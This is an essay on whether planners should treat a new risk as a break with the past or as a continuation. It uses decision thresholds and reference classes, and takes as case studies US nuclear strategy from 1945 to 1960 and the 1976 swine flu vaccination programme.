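# Treating a new risk as a break with the past or as more of the same in policy planning

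## What it means to treat a risk as a break or as more of the same

Governments prepare for epidemics, floods, attacks and dangerous technologies largely by studying earlier ones. Fire services train on fires they have already fought, and health ministries base influenza plans on past seasons. Occasionally a danger does not quite match any earlier one, and officials have to decide how much of the old experience still applies, usually early and with poor information.

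Suppose a regional health officer learns that eleven people in a port town have a lung infection that no laboratory can identify. She has an influenza plan, with a stock of antiviral drugs, a contract for vaccines and rules for closing schools. She should start the plan immediately if the infection behaves like influenza, but if it doesn't, she may lose weeks on it, because the drugs may not work and children may hardly spread the disease.

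A health officer treats a new infection as a **continuation** if she assumes that it follows a known pattern, so that lessons and plans from earlier cases still apply. She treats it as a **break** if she assumes that past experience no longer predicts what the infection will do or which measures will work. Few real cases are entirely one or the other. For example, she could reasonably think that the infection spreads in a new way but that the hospitals' isolation rules are still sound. Howitt, Leonard and Giles (2017) place emergencies on a spectrum of increasing novelty in *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises*, which they wrote for Coast Guard officers.

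### Trend, cause and plans

Arguments over whether something is "unprecedented" often mix three questions: whether a measured trend has changed, whether the cause is new, and whether existing plans and institutions still work. People tend to treat the answer to one as the answer to all three, and some hypothetical cases show why this is a mistake.

In one city, house fires double over two winters because households have bought cheap paraffin heaters. This is a trend break, a lasting change in the level or speed of a measured trend. The cause is familiar, however, and the fire brigade puts the fires out as it always has, but works longer shifts. In another city, a laboratory finds that a bacterium nobody had described before now causes half of the summer's stomach infections. Hospital admissions are the same as every summer, and fluids and hand-washing work as well as ever. In a mountain village,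 a forest fire of ordinary size starts in the ordinary way, but the fire plan fails because thirty of the forty volunteers it relies on now work in a city two hours away.

By the definition above, a break is a change in what a risk does or in which measures work against it. A new cause is only a reason to suspect a break. A changed trend does not prove one either, since the fire chief can plan from the new, higher number. (Researchers measure a sudden change, called a discontinuity, by how many years of earlier progress it equals.) The village is probably the easiest case to overlook, because monitoring systems mostly track hazards and seldom track the people who are supposed to respond.

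Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who study crisis leadership at Harvard, call even a very large emergency "routine" if responders can anticipate it from experience and use existing plans, LoBianco reports in a profile of their programme. In a true crisis, those plans fall short and leaders have to improvise. Howitt and Leonard name three sources of the novelty that turns an emergency into a crisis. One is sheer scale, as in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Another is an unprecedented hazard, such as Covid-19, which responders at first mistook for a more familiar outbreak. The third is a combination of emergencies, as when the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan set off the Fukushima nuclear disaster. On their account, then, familiar hazards such as fires and earthquakes can still cause a crisis.

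Business researchers Sebastian Oelrich and Sergeja Slapničar draw a related distinction, described in Aarhus University's *The risks businesses once filed under "everything else"*. They separate familiar risks that now move faster and at greater scale, such as fake invoices written by AI, from risks that could not have existed before, such as AI systems inventing facts. This helps distinguish a change in trend from a new cause, but it leaves open whether a company's ordinary controls would catch either kind of risk.

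### Familiar does not mean mild

A planner who treats a risk as more of the same may still be predicting a catastrophe. For example, one who expects a new influenza strain to repeat the 1918 pandemic is assuming continuity with the past and will prepare for millions of deaths.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a familiar risk needs little attention. In August 2003 many European officials dismissed a heat wave as ordinary summer weather, and a huge number of people died within about ten days. The French crisis researcher Patrick Lagadec, in *A new cosmology of risks and crises* (2008), puts the toll at 70,000 for Europe and uses the episode to argue for a general break with the past. He holds that this century's crises differ in structure from those of the last, that the lessons of history have lost their relevance, and that best practices can turn into "lethal pitfalls". He supports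 this with a series of striking episodes but doesn't compare the number of crises then and now, so his evidence cannot show that surprises have become more common. The heat wave also fits his thesis badly, because heat is among the oldest hazards and officials who had taken earlier heat waves seriously would arguably have had much of the knowledge they needed.

### One case, many cases, or causes

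The quickest way to judge a new danger is by **analogy**, reasoning that it will behave like one particular earlier case. An analogy comes with a story and often with a ready-made plan. Its main weakness is that a single case cannot show which of its features produced the outcome, so the planner may carry over the wrong ones. (Psychologists have tested in the laboratory how superficial resemblances sway this choice.)

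A planner can also estimate how a new case will go from a set of past cases, called the **reference class**. The **base rate** is how often an outcome occurred within that set. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recommends forecasting construction projects from how comparable projects turned out. The psychological argument for this comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), which found that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and make overoptimistic forecasts anchored on their own plans.

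In a small experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, accepts this result but argues that it applies less widely than people think. Past essays predict the next one because it differs from them no more than they differ from each other. A planner facing an unfamiliar danger does not know whether it resembles past dangers that closely.

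The main weakness of base rates is that they depend on the choice of reference class. Hájek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gives an example from a dispute over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with four past accelerations (animal brains, humans, farming, industry) and extrapolated to a world that doubles its output every week or two. Another participant grouped belief in such a change with prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky's own candidates were the origin of life and the appearance of human design. He calls this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis" and would rather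 reason from causes, accepting that the predictions will be weak and vague.

Reasoning from causes means asking what drives this particular case, such as how the infection enters the lungs and who breathes near whom. It is the only one of these methods that can handle a danger with no precedent. Its weakness, as Hanson argues in his reply to Yudkowsky, is that it relies on longer chains of inference and less well-grounded abstractions. A planner can find every step plausible and still end up far from the truth. The overoptimistic forecasts that Kahneman and Lovallo describe also come from people thinking hard about the details of their own case.

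Researchers disagree about which way planners err. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that planners tend to see every problem as unique. Kaplan and Leonard (2020), in *Novel Risks*, argue that organisations overlook what is new. They say employees miss a new kind of risk because operations look routine, and managers assume someone has dealt with it because risk procedures already exist. Both may be right if people treat their own projects as special and outside events as ordinary.

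### False alarms and misses

A **false alarm** is costly preparation for a danger that does not arrive, and a **miss** is a failure to prepare for one that does. Officials can make either mistake whether they treat a risk as a break or as more of the same. An official who expects a repeat of a past disaster can raise a false alarm, and one who declares a break can cause a miss by discarding old measures that would have worked.

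In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified: the American swine flu programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count is not enough to support that. Their definition leaves out scares that cost people money without any regulation, and some of the unsettled cases may yet prove harmless. The count also can't show how common false alarms are, because nobody knows how many precautions the 88 cases were drawn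 from.

### When preparing pays

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for weighing the two mistakes. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, imagine a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. Evacuating costs C, and a hurricane that hits without an evacuation costs L. If the hurricane has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the governor should evacuate when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L.

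Suppose the health officer can prepare for a break at a cost of 2, and that this averts a loss of 40 if the break is real. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of a break exceeds 2/40, or 5%, so she can be right to prepare even if she thinks continuation is far more likely. At a probability of 10%, doing nothing leads to an average loss of 4, compared with a cost of 2 for preparing, yet the preparation will be a false alarm nine times out of ten. One false alarm is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision.

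If the preparation works only half the time, it averts a loss of 20 on average and the threshold doubles to 10%. In general, the threshold is the cost divided by the product of the loss and the chance that the measure works. That chance may be low for a danger that breaks with experience, because planners chose the measures with older dangers in mind.

She may also be able to wait. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment the "quasi-option value", and the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, sets out when it matters. Delay helps only if the missing knowledge will arrive. Suppose the officer will know for certain within a year whether she faces a break. If she doesn't, she has saved 2. If she does, she pays the 2 then, but some options may have closed because the vaccine factory has sold its capacity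 or the infection has left the port. With a 10% probability of a break and no options lost, waiting costs 0.2 on average, far less than the 2 for preparing now. If late preparation averts only half the loss, waiting costs 10% of 22, or 2.2, and preparing now is slightly better.

| The officer's situation | Preparing at once pays above |
|---|---|
| Now or never, preparation always works | 5% |
| Now or never, preparation works half the time | 10% |
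| Can wait a year, late preparation averts three quarters of the loss | about 17% |
| Can wait a year, late preparation averts half | about 9% |
| Can wait a year, late preparation averts a quarter | about 6% |

A planner facing a new risk cannot undo money spent on a danger that never comes, or damage that grows while she waits. The OECD makes the same point about global warming. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* reports that, in its model, the irreversible damage outweighed the irreversible spending most of the time. The damage would weigh even more heavily in an epidemic that doubles every week.

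The best threshold can be lower or higher than C/L. The rule minimises the average loss, but a government may care more about avoiding ruin, which favours a lower threshold. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the damage. The average loss is lowest when the forecaster wrongly warns on 8% of quiet days, but keeping very large total losses as small as possible requires wrongly warning on 23%. However, false alarms make people less willing to comply, and Roulston and Smith (2004) show that accounting for this can raise the best threshold above C/L.

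Forecasters get their p from computer models that they can check against the weather every day, but the health officer has no similar record to check her estimate against. If one sensible reference class gives her 2% and another gives her 15%, then under the rule she should do nothing if she uses the first and prepare if she uses the second.

### General and scenario-specific preparedness

Planners can partly avoid this problem by investing in protection that depends less on the forecast. A scenario-specific plan, such as a contract for a vaccine against one virus, fits only one form of the danger. **General preparedness** is capacity that helps whichever form the danger takes, such as laboratories, trained staff, spare money and people who have practised working together.

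Suppose the break could take four equally likely forms. A specific plan costs 2 and averts the whole loss of 40, but only in one of the four forms. It therefore averts 10 on average if a break occurs, and is worth its cost if the probability of a break is above 20%. General capacity costs 3 and averts half the loss in every form, so its threshold is 15%. If the officer knew which form the break would take, the specific plan would be far better, with a threshold of 5%. General preparedness has the lower threshold because the officer doesn't know the form, and this holds whatever the size of the loss.

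Lagadec advises training people to be surprised instead of trying to plan for each surprise. The French electricity company EDF has set up what he calls a Rapid Reflection Force, a team separate from the operational crisis staff that asks what the problem really is, which errors to avoid, whom to bring in and what initiative might change the course of events. Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes (2020), in *The Risks You Can't Foresee*, suggest "chief worry officers" who look for anomalies, and incident teams that can take over when no standard procedure fits. The response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows how much coordination such work can involve. LoBianco recounts how Juliette Kayyem, a deputy to the national incident commander, coordinated about fifty federal agencies, including the State Department in case oil reached Cuba, with officials in five states.

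These recommendations come from practitioners' experience and case studies, and nobody has compared matched groups of organisations with and without such teams. General capacity also has limits, since even an excellent crisis team cannot develop a vaccine or build a sea wall in a week.

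## The atomic bomb, 1945–1960: a new kind of weapon or a bigger bomb

When the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, its officers had spent more than three years learning how to destroy cities from the air. They had detailed records of what bombing did to German and Japanese industry, and a large force of bombers and crews. The bomb's physics was plainly a break with the past, since one bomb released as much energy as thousands of tons of ordinary explosive. It was much less obvious whether the bomb was also a break for strategy, and well-informed people disagreed about that for years.

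### How many bombers one bomb replaced

The best-known comparison came from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a body of civilian experts that the War Department had set up in 1944 to study the effects of bombing. Its *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) estimates that it would have taken 220 B-29s carrying conventional bombs to match the Hiroshima bomb, and 125 to match the Nagasaki bomb. The Survey's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* gives slightly lower figures and explains the calculation. Wrecking the same buildings in Hiroshima would have taken 1,600 tons of explosives and incendiaries, and causing comparable casualties would have taken another 500 tons of anti-personnel bombs. At ten tons per plane, this makes 210 planes, assuming the same good weather and weak opposition.

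The Survey also set the two atomic attacks beside the most destructive conventional raid of the war and the average raid on a Japanese city:

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9 March 1945 | Average of 93 city raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |

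Air forces could already do as much total damage as the atomic bomb did. The Tokyo raid burned more than three times the area destroyed at Hiroshima, and the Nagasaki bomb destroyed the same area as an average raid. But the Nagasaki bomb killed about twenty times as many people as that raid, and it needed only one plane.

Other findings also made the bomb look less like a complete break with past experience. Trains ran through Hiroshima again two days after the attack. The big factories on the edge of the city, which produced 74% of its industrial output, could have returned to almost normal operation within a month. In Nagasaki, about 400 people were in tunnel shelters, a few of them almost directly under the explosion, and everyone away from the entrances survived.

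The Survey's officials concluded that the bomb had radically changed many of the old measures of air power but that the more basic principles still held. The bomb made a single bomber 50 to 250 times as destructive, yet an attacker still needed control of the air and an adequate supply of bombs. The officials recommended shelters, evacuation and the dispersal of industry, which were wartime measures on a larger scale. But they did not treat the bomb entirely as more of the same, since they also expected the threat of immediate retaliation to deter an attacker.

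P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist who won the Nobel prize in 1948, had served in the navy and pioneered operational research, the use of statistics to improve military operations. In *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948), he converted atomic bombs into tons of ordinary ones and compared the result with what Germany had withstood. German arms production had kept rising into 1944 under very heavy bombing, so he argued that a few dozen atomic bombs would hardly defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. According to *Russia and the Bomb*, a 1948 review in The Spectator, he concluded that atomic bombs were not an altogether different order of weapon and so did not call for drastically new political treatment.

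Lord Cherwell, who had been Churchill's scientific adviser, attacked the book in the *Daily Telegraph*. A more awkward objection came from Torrey (1949), a journalist who had helped to write the Survey. In *Letters on Blackett's book*, he held that the Survey's data pointed to conclusions quite different from Blackett's. Blackett and William Laurence, who had won a Pulitzer prize for his reporting on the bomb, were extrapolating from the same two explosions, but Torrey noted that Blackett thought thousands of bombs necessary for a decisive result against the Soviet Union, while Laurence thought fifty would be enough.

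### Brodie and the loss of time

The weak point in Blackett's conversion is that Germany had years to absorb its bombs and could clear rubble, move factories and train new crews between raids. Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, built his case on this difference. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he stopped working on sea power within days of Hiroshima to study the new weapon. By February 1946 he and four colleagues had drafted *The Absolute Weapon*, which they published that year.

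In his chapter *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) accepted that ordinary bombs could destroy a city as thoroughly as atomic bombs, but argued that the essential change was the concentration of violence in time. A defence that shot down nine planes out of ten would have ended a campaign of ordinary bombing, but it would not save cities from atomic bombs, because the tenth plane would be enough to destroy one. A country could no longer expect to build up its army and factories after the first blow, as the United States had after Pearl Harbor, and would have to fight with the men and weapons it already had. Brodie called the older expectation "pre-atomic thinking".

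Brodie's most influential argument was that if the victim could strike back, even a victorious aggressor would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation in history, so no victory would be worth it. A good chance of retaliation, or the belief in a good chance, was enough to deter an attack. The United States therefore had to make sure it could retaliate after being hit. Until then the military had existed to win wars, but Brodie wrote that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

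Brodie told officers to be ready to dismiss hard-won wartime experience as possibly irrelevant, but he kept some of it himself. His claims that some bombers always get through and that only occupation would reliably silence enemy launching sites both came from the war. He kept the lessons whose causes still held. For example, some people took comfort from the fact that neither side had used poison gas on any scale. Brodie rejected the analogy because the atomic bomb, unlike gas, was more effective than ordinary bombs and incendiaries, and soldiers had no equivalent of a gas mask against it.

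Brodie got some things wrong. He expected a second country to have the bomb in five to ten years, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. He also doubted that two nuclear powers would fight a major war without using their bombs, because a fear strong enough to prevent their use should also prevent the war. He gave little attention to limited wars like the one that began in Korea in 1950, which the United States fought with infantry, ships and a slow expansion of its forces. Even so, Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) judges that nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future, which seems fair.

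### The attempt at international control

If the bomb was a break, the rules between states might have to change too. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, published a plan drawn up by consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of them. They reasoned that a treaty backed only by inspectors would fail, because the work of making reactor fuel and the work of making bombs are the same for most of the way. They proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Nations would keep only the safe uses, and any government that seized a plant would give the others a clear and early warning. (Some writers on AI have since taken this plan as a model.)

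Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, put it to the United Nations in June 1946 with changes of his own. He wanted certain punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying all existing ones before setting up controls. At the end of the year the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

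Each side had reason to object to the order of steps the other proposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm without any means of checking that others did the same. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and it is doubtful that any version of the plan would have stopped it. Brodie, although he saw the bomb as a break with the past, had warned that an agreement would need safeguards that were almost 100% effective, because a hidden monopoly would be one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. The plan rested on a reasonable belief that the old rules were inadequate, but it required two suspicious governments to trust each other to an unprecedented degree.

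### The bomb in the war plans

In September 1945 the Army Air Forces prepared a study of how many atomic bombs the country needed, which survives in the War Department's *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945). The officers wrote that the atomic bomb could not be regarded as "just another bomb" because it was expensive, impossible to mass-produce, and hard to store, ship and assemble. They saw the bomb as new in how it had to be handled, but planned its use by familiar methods.

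The planners listed 66 Soviet cities of strategic importance and picked out 15 as most urgent. They allotted up to three bombs to each of the 15, for a total of 39, and added 10 for enemy bases and 10 for isolating the battlefield, which made 59. B-29 bombing statistics from the war suggested that 75% of bombs would fall close enough to the target. The Eighth Air Force's worst loss on any one mission early in its campaign over Europe had been 28%, so the planners assumed losses of 35%. Together these figures meant that 48% of the bombs would be effectively delivered, so 123 bombs were needed (59 divided by 0.48). By the same method, the full list of 66 cities required 466.

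General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, thought the planners wanted too many bombs. He pointed out that Hiroshima no longer existed as a city, even though the area of total destruction there was smaller than they required. In any case, the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, far fewer than the planners wanted.

The planners and Brodie agreed that defences would stop many bombers but let many through. The planners treated the losses as a reason to order twice as many bombs. Brodie inferred that the enemy's bombers would get through as well. The study mentions a future in which each side could reach the other's cities, which it calls a "mammoth slug-fest", but the officers made no estimate for that case.

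By 1949 the United States had a detailed war plan, TROJAN, under which the Strategic Air Command would attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee of Army, Navy and Air Force officers what this would achieve. The committee's report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues), estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But the report concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight, and the Red Army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East.

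The committee was told to assume that every planned bomb reached its target, so its estimate was close to a best case. The American military had secretly reached much the same view as Blackett about what the existing bombs could do, though it drew the opposite lesson. Harmon's committee urged every reasonable effort to deliver the maximum number of bombs quickly, because nothing else could do such serious damage so fast. It also warned that atomic attacks would set the pattern for all sides to use weapons of mass destruction. In July 1949 the Joint Chiefs commented that all warfare involves destruction in varying degrees, so the committee's worries about atomic bombing applied to some extent to every form of war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next month.

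### "As available for use as other munitions"

The view of the atomic bomb as simply a bigger bomb reached its high point under President Eisenhower. He wanted to contain the Soviet Union for decades without ruining the economy, and the government had just run a deficit of $9.4 billion. As the Cato Institute (2013) explains, nuclear weapons were a cheap way to protect allies, at least while the Soviet arsenal was small and vulnerable. NSC 162/2, a National Security Council policy paper that Eisenhower approved on 30 October 1953, stated that in the event of hostilities the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". The Council kept this policy secret.

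The discussion three weeks earlier was less clear-cut. The National Security Council's minutes of 7 October 1953 record that Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, asked whether the country intended to use the weapons it was spending so much on. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, repeated that they must somehow "remove the taboo" on using them. Eisenhower told the military to count on them in a general war but not in "minor affairs". He added that nothing would upset the whole world as much as an announcement that the United States had decided to use them.

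Within weeks the two departments disagreed about what they had adopted. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, argued that the paragraph let the military plan on having nuclear weapons available but did not decide that they would be used. He wrote that using them in a limited war might widen the fighting, drive away allies or provoke a nuclear attack, so the President should decide case by case.

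Ordinary munitions do not need a presidential decision each time, but the *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), approved by the State and Defense Departments and the Atomic Energy Commission, reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the President. This arrangement went back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which a civilian commission rather than the armed forces owned all fissionable material. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, the later version of the National Security Council's policy, called for integrating nuclear weapons with the rest of the arsenal but still left their use to the President. The government therefore broke with past practice on who could order the bomb's use but continued it in choosing targets.

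### Why the old routines lasted

This was partly because the break Brodie described had not yet happened. His argument needed two countries that could each destroy the other, and until 1949 only the United States had the bomb. For some years after that, the Soviet Union had few bombs and poor means of delivering them. An American planner who thought of the atomic bomb as a much better way to bomb cities was roughly right during this period, but wrong to treat the situation as permanent, because the Soviet programme was already under way.

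The air force also already had a use for the bomb. The same B-29s carried it, with the same kind of crews, under commanders who had made their careers in strategic bombing. These commanders had statistics on accuracy and losses and a method for calculating how many bombs a list of cities required. They had no wartime data on Brodie's question of how to keep a force safe enough to retaliate. Adjusting their method for the new bomb was easier than admitting that the method addressed the wrong question.

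Planners who treated the atomic bomb as an ordinary weapon were never forced to correct that view, because their plans for war against the Soviet Union were never tested in one, whereas a bad influenza plan fails in its first winter. The view also suited the budget, since it allowed Eisenhower to cut spending on troops. And for a long time it was not absurd. If a war would take thousands of bombs, as Blackett thought, a planner could see the problem as one of supply. By the end of 1955 the United States had more than 2,000.

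### The hydrogen bomb and deterrence

The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and by October 1953 Eisenhower's advisers were discussing Soviet possession of one too. A single hydrogen bomb could destroy the largest city, so arguments over whether it would take three bombs or six no longer made sense. NSC 162/2 contained the purest statement of the view that the atomic bomb was just a bigger bomb, but it also gave a fair summary of why that view would not last. The Council foresaw that "atomic plenty" on both sides could create a stalemate in which neither wished to start a general war, and it expected this to weaken the American threat to answer local attacks with nuclear weapons.

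Eisenhower sometimes treated nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons and sometimes as a new kind. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. A year later he wrote in a private letter that when war comes close to meaning both the enemy's destruction and one's own suicide, exact comparisons of strength are no longer the vital issue. Brodie had made a similar point in 1946, when he wrote that it would make relatively little difference if one side had more bombs.

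In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protests against nuclear weapons spread through many countries. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, in Indochina in 1954, or in the crises over Taiwan.

The target lists still kept growing. In 1959 the Navy proposed a force just large enough to deter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it argued that being able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough, and that 45 submarines carrying Polaris missiles would come close to providing that ability. The government judged this too risky and set up a joint staff to control targeting for the Navy and the Air Force. The staff finished the first single plan for nuclear war in December 1960, by which time the American stockpile had passed 18,000 weapons. The purpose of the force was now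 deterrence, but planners still decided its size in much the same way as in September 1945.

### The later dispute

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the fullest case that the bomb was a break with the past in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). In earlier wars, a country had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy its cities. Once both sides have nuclear forces that can survive an attack, each can destroy the other regardless of who is winning the war, and neither can protect itself. Jervis inferred that the superpowers should avoid war, that serious crises should be rare, and that a lead in warheads should matter little. He had criticised American strategists for "conventionalization", or planning for nuclear weapons as if they were ordinary ones. The behaviour he criticised is also a problem for his argument, because leaders who kept seeking a lead in warheads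 evidently thought it mattered.

John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that there would have been no third world war even without the bomb. He granted that it had shaped budgets and rhetoric, but he thought the superpowers had other reasons to avoid war. They remembered the last one, were broadly content with what they had gained from it, and knew that another would be ruinous even with conventional weapons. He compared nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to a jump from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more horrible to think about, but a person who finds life at all satisfying will avoid both.

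Jervis replied that leaders who start conventional wars usually hope to win quickly and with few losses, and that nuclear weapons take this hope away. The 1930s are the hardest case for Mueller. As Brodie had already observed, revulsion against war was probably deeper then than ever before, and war came because dictators thought that aggression would succeed with few losses. Mueller answers that the war in Europe depended on Hitler, who was exceptional. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb, so the argument depends on how often leaders like Hitler appear. Jervis's argument seems stronger, since a safeguard is most valuable against the unusual leader. On either view, though, most of the 18,000 weapons were unnecessary.

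Neither man's argument fully explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against countries that had none, such as North Korea and North Vietnam. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral and political prohibition developed, partly through public protest, and restrained even officials who did not share it. Dulles's complaint in 1953 is good evidence that such a feeling existed before the Soviet Union could do much damage to American cities. Eisenhower and Smith cited more practical concerns about the reaction of allies and the danger of a wider war. These may be the same prohibition as officials experienced it, because allies objected partly on moral grounds.

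Other scholars, including T. V. Paul, call non-use a "tradition", which a government could abandon if the stakes were high enough. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested public support for non-use in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers, and a majority approved of the strike.

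## Swine flu, 1976: a new virus read as the return of 1918

The United States never had to test its plans for atomic war, but its March 1976 plan against swine flu failed within a year. The government set out to vaccinate the entire population against a virus that had infected a few hundred soldiers on one army post. No epidemic came, and officials stopped the vaccinations after two and a half months because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare form of paralysis.

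In February 1977 Joseph Califano, the new Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, asked a political scientist and a physician at Harvard to find out how this had happened. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) drew on official files, press accounts and interviews with the participants. Neustadt and Fineberg were convinced that party politics had played no part, though many people suspected that President Ford had wanted to look decisive in an election year. They gave more weight to specialists' overconfidence in theories built on very little evidence.

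### The outbreak at Fort Dix

Several thousand army recruits arrived for training at Fort Dix, New Jersey, after the Christmas break in very cold weather, and by mid-January many were ill. One man refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick had the Victoria strain, the ordinary influenza of that winter, but by 13 February laboratories had identified a swine influenza virus in five men, including the one who died. Doctors had rarely seen this type in people since the 1920s. Blood tests revealed eight more cases among men who had already recovered, bringing the total to thirteen.

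None of the patients the Army interviewed had been near pigs, so they had presumably caught the virus from other people. Tests on a sample of recruits suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. Gaydos, Top and colleagues later estimated about 230 in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (2006). They think the virus arrived soon after training resumed on 5 January, peaked late in the month and disappeared in February.

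Nobody found the virus spreading anywhere else. Martin Goldfield, New Jersey's chief epidemiologist, had doctors around the post test their influenza patients, and they found only the Victoria strain. Other army camps, the state health departments and the World Health Organization had no cases of swine flu passing between people either. By early March officials knew that a new virus could spread from person to person and had apparently stopped doing so, a combination specialists had never quite seen before.

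### From Fort Dix to 1918

Most of the specialists nevertheless thought influenza followed a pattern they knew. Influenza viruses change slightly every two or three years, and occasionally their surface proteins change so much that immunity from earlier infections no longer helps. Virologists call this an antigenic shift, and the Fort Dix virus clearly differed from Victoria by such a shift. Leading experts assumed that a pandemic followed every shift. The two well-observed shifts, in 1957 and 1968, had both led to pandemics.

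Two cases were little evidence, and virologists had discovered both viruses because they were already making huge numbers of people ill. A new strain that infected a few hundred people and died out would usually have escaped notice, so no one could tell from the record how often that happened. Walter Dowdle, who ran the virus laboratory at the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) in 1976, later wrote in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that a sizeable outbreak of a new influenza virus does not necessarily lead to a pandemic, at least in the short term.

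The timing also seemed to fit. On 13 February the *New York Times* printed an article by Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza specialists, who wrote that pandemics had come exactly eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. On what he called a "perhaps simplistic reading", the next was due in 1979. The cycle was inferred from only two intervals, and the first was wrong because the virus of 1946–47 had drifted far from its predecessors but had not shifted. Without it, as Dowdle points out, the known pandemics came in 1890, 1918, 1957 and 1968, at intervals of 28, 39 and 11 years. In the last week of January 1976, while recruits at Fort Dix were falling ill, a working group in Switzerland was already discussing whether the cycle was real. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, accepts that the intervals were not regular.

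Another theory held that influenza had a limited number of strains and that old ones returned once enough people had been born who had never been exposed to them. Some elderly people already had antibodies against the viruses of 1957 and 1968 before those pandemics arrived, presumably from childhood infections. Virologists matched the 1957 virus to a pandemic around 1890 and the 1968 virus to one around 1900, so the theory implied that the 1918 virus would return next. The evidence was good for the 1968 virus, since more than 90% of the very old had antibodies and they died less often than expected. It was poor for the 1957 virus, since three laboratories had found antibodies among the elderly but three others had found no link with any age group.

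The two theories did not agree about dates. The proponents of recycling expected a swine-like virus between about 1985 and 1991, and Kilbourne's cycle pointed to 1979. An outbreak in 1976 was early for both, yet it seemed to bear them out. (An old strain did return in 1977, but it was almost identical to a laboratory strain from 1950, and Dowdle thinks human negligence released it.)

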